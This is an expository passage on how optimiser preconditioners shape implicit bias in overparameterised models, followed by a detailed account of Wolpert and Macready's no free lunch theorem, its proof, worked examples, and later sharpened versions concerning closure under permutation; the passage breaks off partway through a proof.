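# The no free lunch theorem for optimisation and what it implies about fixed inductive biases

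## What do optimisers, preconditioners and inductive biases do?

David Wolpert and William Macready published the no free lunch theorem for optimisation in 1997. It concerns methods that search for the lowest value of a function without trying the same point twice. On average over all possible functions, every such method performs equally well, so a method that does better than another on some problems must do worse on others. Machine learning researchers now cite the theorem when they argue about whether an algorithm that trains neural networks well on one task can do so on all tasks.

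### Training and the preconditioned update

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Write θ for the whole list of them. Training starts from N examples, each an input xᵢ together with the right answer yᵢ, its label. A loss ℓ measures how far the model's output on one example is from the label, and training looks for parameters that make the average loss small:

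L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

*OmniOpt* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than a hundred training algorithms, expresses both the pretraining of language models and their supervised fine-tuning in this form.

The average loss on those N examples is the training error. People who build models care about the test error, which is the average loss on new inputs from the same source (theorists call it "expected risk" or "population risk"). The test error can be much higher than the training error, because a model with enough parameters can reproduce the label of every training example and still be wrong on nearly all other inputs. Training acts only on L, so it affects the test error only indirectly.

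The gradient ∇L(θ) lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. An optimiser, in the sense that matters here, is the rule that turns gradients into changes of the parameters. The simplest rule takes a small step against the gradient and repeats. Most optimisers in current use multiply the gradient by a matrix P first:

θ ← θ − η P ∇L(θ)

η is the learning rate, which sets the overall length of the step, and P is the preconditioner. For large models, each step computes the gradient from a small random batch of examples. This makes the gradient noisy (hence "stochastic" gradient descent, or SGD), but P plays the same role.

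Suppose a model has two parameters and P is the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1. The step along the first parameter is then four times as long as it would have been, and the step along the second stays the same. Entries off the diagonal let the gradient on one parameter move another. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives a neat way to see what this amounts to. If g is the gradient, the step Δ = −ηPg is exactly the one that minimises

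g·Δ + (1/2η) Δᵀ P⁻¹ Δ

where the first term is the predicted change in the loss and the second is a charge for moving. The preconditioner sets the scale of charges: movement is cheap in the directions where P is large and expensive where P is small. (P has to be positive definite, meaning that it reverses or flattens no direction, so that a short enough step always lowers the loss.)

The five optimisers that matter most for what follows differ in their choice of P.

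- Gradient descent (GD) uses the identity matrix, P = I, and so leaves the gradient alone.
- Newton's method uses the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It approximates the loss near the current point by a quadratic bowl and steps to the bottom of the bowl, which means long steps where the loss curves gently and short ones where it curves sharply.
- Natural gradient descent (NGD) uses the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change when the parameters move. In linear regression the Fisher matrix is the covariance matrix of the inputs, so NGD takes longer steps in directions along which the inputs vary little.
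- Adam uses a diagonal matrix. It divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of that parameter's squared gradients, and it also smooths the gradient over recent steps.
- Muon treats the parameters of a layer as a matrix. The gradient for such a matrix factors as G = UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold directions and Σ holds their strengths, the singular values. Muon's step is approximately UVᵀ, in which every non-zero strength equals 1.

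Muon belongs in the list because its step is also a matrix times the gradient. *Spectral Flattening Is All Muon Needs* (2026) writes the step as (GGᵀ)^(−1/2) G. However, Muon recomputes the matrix from the gradient at every step.

Newton's method and NGD are mostly used in theory in their exact form, because the Hessian or the Fisher matrix of a model with seven billion parameters would have 49 quintillion entries. Adam replaces the matrix with a diagonal one, which needs only one number per parameter. The variant AdamW, which also shrinks the weights a little at each step, is the standard optimiser for language models according to *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). The same paper cites a 2025 finding that Muon trains models of several billion parameters at roughly twice AdamW's compute efficiency. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) looks at mixture-of-experts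 models, which activate only some of their parameters for each input. It reports that the open frontier models of this kind released since 2025 with published recipes use Muon as their main optimiser and keep AdamW for a few groups of parameters such as embeddings.

### Reaching a low loss sooner, and reaching a different solution

A preconditioner can do two separate things, and much of the confusion in this area comes from running them together.

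A preconditioner can speed up training. Take the loss L = ½(100a² + b²), a valley with steep walls along a and a gently sloping floor along b. Its condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, is 100. Gradient descent has to keep the learning rate η below 0.02, or its steps in a overshoot further each time. With η = 0.01, a drops to zero in one step, but b shrinks by only 1% per step and takes about 690 steps to reach a thousandth of its starting value. Newton's method uses the preconditioner P = diag(1/100, 1) here, and with η = 1 it reaches the minimum in one step.

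Both routes end at the same place because the update stops only where P∇L = 0, and for a positive definite P that happens only where ∇L = 0. A fixed preconditioner therefore does not create or remove minima. If the loss has one minimum, every optimiser that converges ends there, and the choice of optimiser affects only the rate. *To Each Optimizer a Norm, To Each Norm its Generalization* (2020) makes this point about the older kind of regularised model with fewer parameters than examples.

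Modern networks usually have far more parameters than that. Varma and Hassibi (2025) note in *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression* that the training loss then typically has infinitely many global optima, which all fit the training data perfectly but perform differently on new data. The optimiser's path now matters because it determines which optimum training reaches.

Zhao works through the smallest case, which has two parameters and one example. The input is (1, 2), the label is 1, and the model predicts θ₁ + 2θ₂, so every point on the line θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 1 has zero training error. The gradient is always a multiple of (1, 2), so GD starting from (0, 0) moves in that direction until it meets the line at (1/5, 2/5), the point on the line nearest the origin. In linear regression generally, GD from zero ends at the perfect fit with the smallest Euclidean norm, because every GD step is a combination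 of the training inputs. Any part of θ perpendicular to all of those inputs would lengthen θ without changing any training prediction, and GD never adds such a part. From a different starting point, GD ends at the perfect fit closest to that point, as *Deep learning* (2021) notes.

With P = diag(4, 1) on the same problem, each step is a multiple of (4, 2) instead of (1, 2), and the path meets the line at (1/2, 1/4). The training error is again zero. *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (Amari, Ba and colleagues, 2020) gives the general rule for linear regression: with a fixed P, training from zero ends at the perfect fit that minimises θᵀP⁻¹θ, the squared Euclidean norm with the directions reweighted.

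A preconditioner that changes during training can move the endpoint even further. Suppose P is diagonal, with each entry equal to the current size of the parameter it multiplies, and both parameters start at a tiny positive value. Small parameters then barely move, while larger ones change quickly. In the example, θ₂ grows faster than θ₁, and the path ends close to (0, 1/2). Zhao reaches this solution by writing each parameter as a square and running ordinary GD on the square roots, which produces the same motion apart from a constant factor.

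So one training example yields three solutions from three choices of P. Which is best on new data? That depends on the true rule behind the labels, and the example is consistent with many rules. Two of them are "the answer is the first input", with parameters (1, 0), and "the answer is half the second input", with parameters (0, 1/2). If the new inputs vary equally and independently in both directions, with variance 1, the average squared errors come out like this:

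| Preconditioner | Solution reached | Test error if the true rule is (1, 0) | Test error if the true rule is (0, 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (GD) | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| diag(4, 1) | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Current parameter sizes, tiny start | about (0, 0.5) | about 1.25 | about 0 |

The matrix diag(4, 1) improves on GD under one rule and does clearly worse under the other, and the training data give no way to tell which rule holds.

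Amari and colleagues point out that if the Fisher matrix is estimated from the training examples, the preconditioned steps remain combinations of the training inputs, and training ends at exactly the same solution as GD, by a different path and often faster. If the Fisher matrix is computed over the whole population of inputs, the solution generally differs. From here on, NGD refers to this population version.

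Neural networks are harder to analyse because their loss surfaces have many separate minima, and the early steps of training can affect which one the parameters approach. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have judged optimisers almost entirely on speed because their picture of training comes from problems with a single minimum. In one experiment, Pascanu and colleagues trained a small network on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit dataset in turn, once each with SGD, AdamW and Shampoo (roughly, an Adam that also accounts for interactions between parameters), from the same starting point. The network trained with Shampoo represented its inputs in fewer dimensions and did better than the others when tested on all three versions after training. The experiment is small and meant as an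 illustration of the paper's position, but it shows that the solutions differed in kind, beyond any difference in how fast the loss fell.

### Inductive bias and implicit bias

An inductive bias is anything that makes training favour one solution over others that fit the data equally well. Learning from a finite sample requires one, because the data don't determine the right answer at points outside the sample.

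A hard inductive bias rules some solutions out, while a soft one only makes some less favoured. A convolutional network for images has a hard bias. It uses the same weights at every position in the picture, so it cannot apply a separate rule to the top left corner. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) uses a soft bias as its running example, a high-degree polynomial with a penalty on its coefficients that grows with the power of x. The polynomial can fit almost anything, but if the data lie on a straight line, the penalty favours that line, and the higher powers contribute only when the data can't be fitted well without them.

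Wilson's penalty is part of the loss, whereas the bias of GD in the two-parameter example comes from the starting point and the geometry of the steps. Researchers call this part of the inductive bias the implicit bias, or implicit regularisation. Sometimes an explicit penalty would have the same effect. Zhao shows that if one adds a penalty proportional to the squared norm of θ to a linear regression loss, then lets the penalty shrink to zero, the solution tends to the one that GD reaches without a penalty.

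The older word "regularisation" can mislead here. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) adopts a useful distinction between regularisation proper, which gives up some fit to the training data for a simpler model, and inductive bias, which chooses among models that already fit the data perfectly. Zhao warns that "implicit regularisation" does not guarantee good results on new data. The term means that the algorithm favours some solutions, and whether this helps depends on the data.

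The effect of optimisers, preconditioners and inductive biases depends on how tightly the data constrain the model. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) reports an experiment that fits polynomials of various degrees to three target functions while varying the strength of the inductive bias. The strength made no difference to the best achievable test error when there were fewer parameters than data points. With more parameters than data points, it could raise or lower the error, but the error was much more sensitive to the number of parameters.

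### The claim about preconditioners

An optimiser chosen for its speed therefore also brings a bias. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) argue that the popular optimiser Muon gains its speed by losing GD's tendency to learn simple solutions first. They add that faster optimisation is "rarely a free lunch".

In the table above, each choice of P that does well under one rule does worse under the other. If this holds in general, so that any gain on some tasks is offset by losses on the rest, it is hard to see why any fixed bias would be worth having, or why anyone should look for a better general-purpose optimiser. Yet many practitioners use AdamW for nearly everything, and it works well for them. Either the losses fall on tasks that nobody ever meets, or something in the argument is wrong.

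The narrower claim about preconditioners can be tested by proof and by experiment. Yoshida and Nitanda (2025), in *How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?*, argue that a preconditioner helps only when its built-in bias matches the structure of the task, so none is good or bad in itself. They present this as a middle position between researchers who think preconditioning harms performance on new data and researchers who think it helps, and as consistent with the 1997 no free lunch theorem.

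## What does the theorem say, and why is it true?

The 1997 theorem is about a set of points, each with a cost, and a method that looks up costs one at a time, trying to find a low one. This setting is simpler than neural network training because it has no gradients, training examples or test error. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) asked what can be proved about such methods without assuming anything about the problems.

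### The model

Let X be the search space, a finite set of points, and Y a finite set of possible costs. For example, X might contain every order in which a van could visit thirty towns, and Y the possible lengths of the trip. Finiteness is a minor restriction in practice, because a computer that stores a cost in 32 or 64 bits can represent only finitely many costs.

A cost function f assigns one cost from Y to each point of X. There are |Y| choices at each of |X| points, so there are |Y|^|X| cost functions. Ten points and two costs give 1,024 functions, and a hundred points and ten costs give 10^100.

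A search algorithm is a rule that takes a record of the search so far and returns a point not yet visited. The record, written d_m, lists the m points already visited, in order, with their costs. The new point and its cost then join the record, and the algorithm repeats. This is called "black-box" search because the algorithm learns only the cost of each point it visits. Evolutionary algorithms, which generate new candidates from the better old ones, fit this description, as does simulated annealing, which moves from point to point and accepts fewer uphill moves as time goes on. Branch and bound does not fit, because it discards whole groups of candidates by examining the cost of partial solutions, which requires knowing how the cost is built up.

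Performance can be any function Φ of the sequence of costs found, such as the lowest cost among them or the number of evaluations needed to get below a threshold. Φ doesn't depend on the points themselves or the time taken.

Every evaluation counts, including evaluations of points the algorithm doesn't move to. Hill-descending, for example, evaluates all the neighbours of the current point and moves to the one with the lowest cost. If a point has twenty neighbours, none of them evaluated before, one move takes twenty evaluations.

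The assumption that algorithms never revisit a point needs defending, because many algorithms in real use keep no record of the points they have visited. Wolpert and Macready argue that the amount of revisiting depends in a complicated way on both the algorithm and the cost function, so no one can simply subtract its effect. They therefore count only distinct points when comparing algorithms. Igel and Toussaint (2003), in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, point out that adding a database of visited points to an algorithm that revisits them turns it into one that does not.

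### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 of the 1997 paper states that for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, any number of steps m and any sequence of costs d_m^y = (y₁, …, y_m),

Σ_f P(d_m^y | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d_m^y | f, m, a₂)

The sum runs over all |Y|^|X| cost functions. P(d_m^y | f, m, a) is the probability that algorithm a, run for m steps on f, finds exactly the costs in d_m^y, in that order. If the algorithm involves no randomness, this probability is 1 or 0, and the sum counts the functions on which a produces d_m^y. So for any sequence of costs, such as (7, 3, 3, 5), the number of functions on which a₁ produces it equals the number on which a₂ does.

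Performance depends only on the sequence of costs, and each sequence is produced by the same number of functions whichever algorithm is used, so all algorithms have the same average on every performance measure. As Igel and Toussaint restate the theorem, the number of functions on which an algorithm achieves any given score is the same for all algorithms, so their best cases, worst cases and spread are also the same.

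The proof counts the functions on which a given deterministic algorithm produces a target sequence (y₁, …, y_m).

1. The record is empty at the start, so the algorithm begins at the same point x₁ on every function. The functions with f(x₁) = y₁ can take any value at the other |X| − 1 points, so there are |Y|^(|X|−1) of them.
2. All of these functions have now produced the same record, so the algorithm goes to the same next point x₂ on all of them. Because x₂ is new, the condition f(x₁) = y₁ does not restrict f(x₂). The |Y| possible costs at x₂ are therefore equally common among the remaining functions, and exactly one function in |Y| has f(x₂) = y₂. That leaves |Y|^(|X|−2).
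3. Each further step divides the number by |Y| again. After m steps, |Y|^(|X|−m) functions remain.

The final number depends on |X|, |Y| and m, but not on the algorithm. A different algorithm would visit different points and so pick out a different group of functions, but the group would be the same size, which proves the theorem.

Step 2 relies on the ban on revisits, because if x₂ could be the same point as x₁, its cost would already be fixed and the count would be different.

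The published proof is an induction on m that follows the same idea with more bookkeeping. Köppen, Wolpert and Macready (2001) gave a simpler version in reply to a paper that raised technical points about the original. The result also holds for algorithms that make random choices. Such an algorithm could make all its random draws in advance, which amounts to picking one deterministic algorithm at random from a collection. Every algorithm in the collection has the same count, so the average count is the same too.

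Averaging over all functions is the same as choosing one at random by rolling a separate |Y|-sided die for every point. The algorithm can uncover the dice in any order, but the earlier rolls carry no information about the next one, so choosing it carefully doesn't help. English, in *Evaluation of Evolutionary and Genetic Optimizers*, describes this as a conservation of information, meaning that the choice of points is statistically independent of the values found there.

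### Three points and two costs

The smallest interesting case has three points, each with a cost of 0 or 1, which makes eight possible functions. Each algorithm gets two evaluations to find a 0. Algorithm A always visits point 1 and then point 2. Algorithm B also starts at point 1, but then visits point 3 if the cost at point 1 was 1, and point 2 if it was 0.

| Costs at points 1, 2, 3 | Costs found by A | Costs found by B |
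|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each of the four possible cost pairs appears twice in A's column and twice in B's, which matches the formula |Y|^(|X|−m) = 2^(3−2) = 2. Both algorithms find a 0 on six of the eight functions.

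The two algorithms behave differently, though. A succeeds and B fails when the costs are 1, 0, 1, and the reverse happens when they are 1, 1, 0. B uses what it has learned and A does not, but this gives B no advantage across all eight functions. B would be the better choice if point 3 tended to have a low cost whenever point 1 had a high one, but among the eight functions that pattern is no more common than its opposite.

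### What the tie means for comparing algorithms

Wolpert and Macready give a surprising example. Averaged over all |Y|^|X| functions, hill climbing, which moves to the highest neighbour, is no better at finding a function's highest value than hill descending, which moves to the lowest. On most of these functions, neighbouring points have unrelated values, so a high neighbour is no sign that still higher values lie nearby. Hill climbing does better on functions with gentle slopes and worse by the same total amount on the others.

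The same holds against random search, which picks unvisited points at random. An algorithm that beats random search on some functions must do worse, on average, over all the rest. Wolpert and Macready concluded that comparisons of a particular algorithm on a few sample problems are "of limited utility" and that readers should be very wary of generalising from them.

The theorem fixes only an algorithm's total cost over all functions, so Strauss and Balasubramanian go too far in *No Free Lunch*, a commentary from the Santa Fe Institute's press, when they write that to show an algorithm is better on a benchmark is to prove that it is worse. With a hundred points and ten possible costs, there are 10^100 functions. If an algorithm beats another by an average of one unit of cost on a benchmark of 1,000 functions, its average loss over the others is about 10^−97 units. The theorem allows the loss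 to be spread that thinly or to fall on another 1,000 functions at a full unit each. Neither case matters to a user who never meets the functions on which the algorithm loses.

Wolpert and Macready also show that, if costs are numbered from 1 to a large |Y|, the lowest cost found in m evaluations is about |Y|/(m + 1) when averaged over all functions, whatever the algorithm and however big the search space. The average is therefore about a tenth of |Y| after nine evaluations and a hundredth after 99. Any method soon finds a low cost on a typical function because low costs are scattered throughout the search space. Wolpert and Macready propose the formula as a benchmark, since an algorithm whose best cost does not fall faster than this on a given problem is doing no better there than on a function picked at random.

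Finding the very best point is another matter. Igel and Toussaint give the average number of evaluations needed to reach an optimal point when exactly n of the |X| points are optimal:

(|X| + 1)/(n + 1)

All algorithms tie within this smaller set of functions too, so we can calculate the average for the simplest one, which evaluates the points in a fixed order. The n optimal points split the |X| − n others into n + 1 stretches, including the one before the first optimal point and the one after the last. Over all placements of the optimal points, each stretch has the same average length, (|X| − n)/(n + 1). The algorithm evaluates every point in the first stretch and then the first optimal point, so it needs (|X| − n)/(n + 1) + 1 = (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) evaluations on average. In the three-point example with a single 0, this is (3 + 1)/2 = 2. Algorithm A, extended to visit point 3 last, needs 1,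 2 and 3 evaluations on the three functions with a single 0. Algorithm B, extended to visit whichever point is left, needs 1, 3 and 2.

For a search space of a million points the numbers are discouraging:

| Optimal points among 1,000,000 | Average evaluations to find one |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 500,000 |
| 9 | about 100,000 |
| 999 | about 1,000 |

No algorithm improves on these averages without some restriction on the functions, beyond the number of optimal points.

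Wolpert and Macready also held one cost function fixed and averaged over algorithms. Suppose two algorithms have each run for a while on the same problem, and the user must pick one to continue with. Averaged over all pairs of algorithms that would have produced the observed records, picking the one that has found the lower cost gives no better results from then on than picking the other. The reason is similar to that in the main proof. An algorithm's past behaviour shows how its rule responds to the records it has already met, but its response to longer records could be anything. The average includes a vast number of rules that no one would write down, so the result is a weak argument against picking the better performer in practice. But it does show that this choice relies on an assumption about how algorithms are related to the problem, and in 1997 Wolpert and Macready called these assumptions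 "currently poorly understood".

### Performance as an inner product

The fourth part of the 1997 paper gives the theorem a geometric form, and this is where the idea of matching an algorithm to its problems becomes exact. Suppose the problem comes from some probability distribution P(f) over cost functions. The probability that algorithm a finds a given sequence of costs is then

P(d_m^y | m, a) = Σ_f P(d_m^y | f, m, a) P(f)

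The right-hand side is an inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. Each list has one entry per cost function. The list v_a holds the probability that the algorithm produces the sequence on each function, and it depends on the algorithm but not on the world. The list p holds the probability of meeting each function in the world, whichever algorithm is used.

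The same works for any outcome, such as finding a 0 within two evaluations in the three-point example. With the functions in the order of the table, the lists are

- v_A = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0)
- v_B = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0)

If all eight functions are equally likely, every entry of p is 1/8 and both products equal 6/8. If instead the function with costs 1, 0, 1 has probability 0.3 and each of the others has probability 0.1, algorithm A succeeds with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.6. If the function with costs 1, 1, 0 has probability 0.3 and each of the others has 0.1, A succeeds with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.8.

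In geometric terms, the uniform distribution points along the diagonal of a space with one axis for each objective function. The theorem is equivalent to all algorithms having the same projection onto that diagonal. For a particular sequence of m costs, a deterministic algorithm's vector has a one for each function on which the algorithm produces that sequence, and zeros elsewhere. Every such vector has |Y|^(|X|−m) ones, so the vectors all have the same length and make the same angle with the diagonal, which places them on a cone around it. An algorithm does well on a class of problems when its vector is closely aligned with that class, but this makes it less aligned with other problems.

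Wolpert and Macready describe an algorithm with this leaning as "aligned" with the problems. Their example is the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. In their view, years of research have produced algorithms aligned with the distribution of travelling salesman problems that interest researchers, though no one has written that distribution down. They concede that writing it down would be hard, and that finding the best algorithm for a known distribution often looks hard too. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining why an algorithm succeeded than for building one. The match may even be luck, since the product does not depend on whether the designer knows p.

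The uniform distribution is a reference direction in this picture, and Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, insists that it was never meant as a belief about real problems. Each axis stands for a whole cost function, whereas a preconditioner stretches or shrinks directions that are combinations of a model's parameters. Alignment therefore means something different in each case, and linking the two would need a separate argument.

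### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem measures effort in evaluations, and Wolpert and Macready place measures such as wall-clock time outside its scope. Suppose one algorithm needs a second to choose its next point and another needs an hour. If evaluations are quick, the faster algorithm is plainly better, but the theorem doesn't cover that difference. It also leaves out memory and programming effort.

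The theorem covers only algorithms that never return to a point, and repeated visits can change average performance. In the three-point example, an algorithm that spends both evaluations on point 1 finds a 0 on only four of the eight functions, while A and B each find one on six. Repeats can be useful when evaluations are noisy. In a multi-armed bandit problem, for instance, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts and learns more about a machine by playing it again, so the theorem need not hold there.

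One algorithm can beat another on more functions than it loses on, even though their totals over all functions are equal, because it may win often by a little and lose rarely by a lot. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, the 1995 report in which Wolpert and Macready first stated the result, says that, "loosely speaking", if algorithm A beats B on some functions, B must beat A on exactly as many. This is false if taken literally. As Wolpert's later chapter makes explicit, the totals balance only when each win is weighted by its size.

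The 1997 paper shows this with a construction. Each of three points can have a cost of 1, 2 or 3, so there are 27 functions, and each algorithm makes two evaluations.

- Algorithm C starts at point 1. It goes to point 2 if the cost was 1 or 2, and to point 3 if it was 3.
- Algorithm D starts at point 2. It goes to point 1 if the cost was 1 and to point 3 if it was 2. To complete the rule, let it go to point 1 after a 3.

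The score is 2 for finding the costs 2 and 3 in either order, 0 for finding 1 and 2, and 1 for anything else, and a higher score is better. When points 1, 2 and 3 have costs 1, 2 and 3, C finds 1 and 2 and scores 0, while D finds 2 and 3 and scores 2. Across all 27 functions, D wins by two once and by one three times, C wins by one five times but never by two, and they tie on the other 18. Their average scores are equal, as the theorem requires, but someone who feared a large defeat would choose D.

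Wolpert and Macready call this a head-to-head minimax distinction. It can arise only if the two algorithms visit some of the same points. In 1997 they did not know how common such asymmetries were, and in 2020 Wolpert still listed the question as open. He speculated that such asymmetries might one day justify some of the rules of thumb that nearly everyone uses. The scoring rule in this example is artificial, so the example proves only that the asymmetry is possible.

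The paper's other main theorem covers costs that change during the search. Before each evaluation after the first, a transformation turns the current cost function into another. The transformation has to be one-to-one, so that different functions never become the same. Averaged over all such transformations, every algorithm again has the same chance of finding any given sequence of costs, apart from the first cost, which depends on the starting function and the point where the algorithm begins. Algorithms can perform differently if the transformation is known. For example, if the costs all move one place along a row of points at every step, an algorithm that moves with them will keep finding the same cost, whatever the starting function, and other algorithms will not.

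*Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (Wolpert and Macready, 2005) gives a clearer exception. It studies self-play, in which a program uses training games to choose a champion strategy that must then face an opponent. The champion's score is the worst payoff it could suffer, which depends on replies that may never have come up in training. The proof of the original theorem doesn't apply here because it requires performance to depend only on the costs found.

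Their small example has two moves, two possible replies to each, and payoffs of either 1/2 or 1, which makes 16 payoff functions. Suppose that in training, move 1 earned 1/2 against one reply and move 2 earned 1 against one reply. Four of the 16 functions are consistent with these results. Move 1 has a worst payoff of 1/2 in all four. Move 2 has a worst payoff of 1/2 in two of them and 1 in the other two, an average of 3/4. A rule that picks the move with the higher average worst payoff therefore beats the opposite rule on average over all functions.

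The choice of training games also matters. With ten moves, ten replies to each and payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1, a champion chosen without training has an average worst-case payoff of 0.091. Ten training games that try one reply to each move raise this to about 0.100, and ten that try every reply to a single move raise it to about 0.123. The proof establishes that some algorithms do better on average, although the paper's introduction calls them superior "for all problems". In the paper's simulations, trying every reply to a single move does at least as well as trying one reply to each move on between 62% and 74% of payoff functions, depending on the number of moves.

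According to Wolpert and Macready, the exception does not extend to evolution in nature. Species that evolve against one another produce no champion for a final contest, so the score need not depend on anything beyond what has already happened, and the theorem applies again as long as exactly the same situation never recurs.

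## For which sets of problems does the theorem hold?

The 1997 theorem averages over every function from X to Y. Someone who schedules deliveries or tunes engines faces a much smaller set of problems, and the original proof doesn't establish whether all algorithms also perform equally well on average over that set. In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved that when all the functions in a set are equally likely, all algorithms have the same average on every performance measure if and only if the set is closed under permutation. Researchers call this the sharpened no free lunch theorem.

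### Closure under permutation

Permuting a function means shuffling its costs among the search points. A set of functions is closed under permutation if every shuffle of every member is also in the set.

Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, illustrate this with the 16 functions that assign a cost of 0 or 1 to the four points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). If we write each function as its four costs in that order, 1000 is the function with a cost of 1 at (0,0) and 0 elsewhere. The set {1000, 0100, 0010, 0001} is closed, because moving the single 1 to another point gives another member of the set. Adding 1100 makes the set no longer closed, because swapping the costs at (0,1) and (1,0) turns 1100 into 1010, which is missing.

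One algorithm can outperform another because some functions are missing from the set. Suppose we score an algorithm by the number of evaluations it needs to find a cost of 1, where fewer is better. On the four functions with a single 1, any fixed order of visiting the points needs 1, 2, 3 and 4 evaluations, once each, for an average of 2.5. On 1100, an algorithm that starts at (0,0) needs one evaluation, while an algorithm that starts with (1,0) and (1,1) needs three. Over the five functions, their averages are 2.2 and 2.6. If we add the other five functions with two 1s, the set is closed again and both averages are 2.0.

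Shuffling never changes how many points have each cost. These counts make up the function's histogram, and any two functions with the same histogram are shuffles of each other. The 16 functions therefore fall into five classes:

| Number of 1s | Functions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0000 |
| 1 | 1000, 0100, 0010, 0001 |
| 2 | 1100, 1010, 1001, 0110, 0101, 0011 |
| 3 | 1110, 1101, 1011, 0111 |
| 4 | 1111 |

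Each class is closed, and a set is closed exactly when it contains every class either completely or not at all.

Searching a function drawn at random from one class is like turning over cards from a shuffled deck when the player knows which cards are in it. From the cards already turned over, the player can work out which cards remain but not where any of them lies, so the chances are the same for every remaining position. All algorithms therefore perform equally well on average over each class, and so over any union of classes.

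### How rare closed sets are

Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, counted the closed sets. The number of classes is the number of possible histograms, which is the number of ways to divide |X| points among |Y| costs, C(|X| + |Y| − 1, |X|). A closed set includes or leaves out each class, so the number of non-empty closed sets is

2^C(|X|+|Y|−1, |X|) − 1

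With four points and two costs there are C(5, 4) = 5 classes and 2⁵ − 1 = 31 closed sets. The 16 functions have 2¹⁶ − 1 = 65,535 non-empty subsets in all, so about 0.05% of them are closed. The share falls quickly as the problem grows:

| Points | Costs | Closed sets | All non-empty sets | One set is closed in about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 15 | 255 | 17 |
| 4 | 2 | 31 | 65,535 | 2,100 |
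| 3 | 3 | 1,023 | 134,217,727 | 131,000 |
| 5 | 2 | 63 | 4,294,967,295 | 68 million |
| 8 | 2 | 511 | 1.2 × 10^77 | 2 × 10^74 |

Igel and Toussaint conclude that someone who says the theorem does not apply because "I'm only interested in a subset" of all functions is almost certainly right, provided the subset is chosen uniformly at random. This is a strange condition to rely on, since the usual complaint against the 1997 theorem is that real problems are not drawn uniformly at random from all functions. Real families of problems are not random draws from all families either.

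The gap between algorithms also tends to be very small on a random set. Such a set contains about half of all functions, and the average over a random half of a huge collection is extremely close to the average over the whole. With 10^100 functions, two algorithms would typically differ by something like 10^−50 units of cost. The count therefore shows that an exact tie is rare, but not that the differences are large enough to notice.

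### Limits on steepness and on local minima

Igel and Toussaint recognised that their count was inconclusive, because the number of closed sets also grows rapidly with problem size, and these might be the sets that matter in practice. They therefore gave a second argument, based on what real problems look like.

In most real search spaces, some pairs of points are neighbours and others aren't. Two engine settings that differ by one notch are neighbours, for example. A shuffle can put any two costs on neighbouring points, wherever those costs were before.

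Suppose a family of functions has a limit on steepness, so that a function's highest and lowest costs never occur at neighbouring points. With five points in a row, the costs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 obey this limit, but shuffling them can give 1, 5, 2, 3, 4, which does not. Any function with at least two different costs can be shuffled out of the family, so the family is not closed under shuffling.

A limit on the number of local minima, points whose neighbours all have higher costs, works similarly. For example, two strings of three bits can be called neighbours if they differ in one bit. A function that gives cost 1 to strings with an even number of ones and cost 0 to the rest has four local minima, the most possible. A function whose cost equals the first bit has none, because every string with cost 0 has neighbours that also have cost 0. Both functions have four 0s and four 1s, so each is a shuffle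 of the other. A family that contains the second function but not the first is therefore not closed.

These arguments assume very little about the neighbour relation. It can depend on a single component of the search space, and it can be based on what the points represent instead of how they are encoded. If bit strings stand for whole numbers, for example, two strings can count as neighbours when their numbers are adjacent. It is hard to think of a practical problem without some limit of this kind, so these arguments are a much better reason than the count to expect practical families to break the condition.

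### When some functions are likelier than others

The sharpened theorem assumes that all functions in the set are equally likely, which is also unrealistic. A delivery company, for example, meets some road networks far more often than others. English had already shown that algorithms perform equally well on average if the function's value at each point is drawn independently from the same distribution, even if that distribution is not uniform. This condition is sufficient but not necessary.

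Igel and Toussaint found that all algorithms perform equally on every performance measure if and only if any two functions with the same histogram are equally likely to be met. Matthew Streeter derived the same result independently.

The proof that the condition is sufficient uses the classes from the table above. If all the functions in a class are equally likely, all algorithms have the same average performance on that class. The overall average is a weighted sum of the class averages, so it is also the same for all algorithms.

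For the other direction, suppose f and g have the same histogram but different probabilities.

1. Let algorithm a visit all the points in some fixed order, and let s be the sequence of costs that it finds on f.
2. Because g is a shuffle of f, there is another fixed order that produces s on g. Call the algorithm that uses it b. If f is 1100 and a follows the listed order, then s is 1, 1, 0, 0. If g is 1010, b visits (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1).
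3. Score 1 for finding exactly the sequence s over the whole space, and 0 for anything else.
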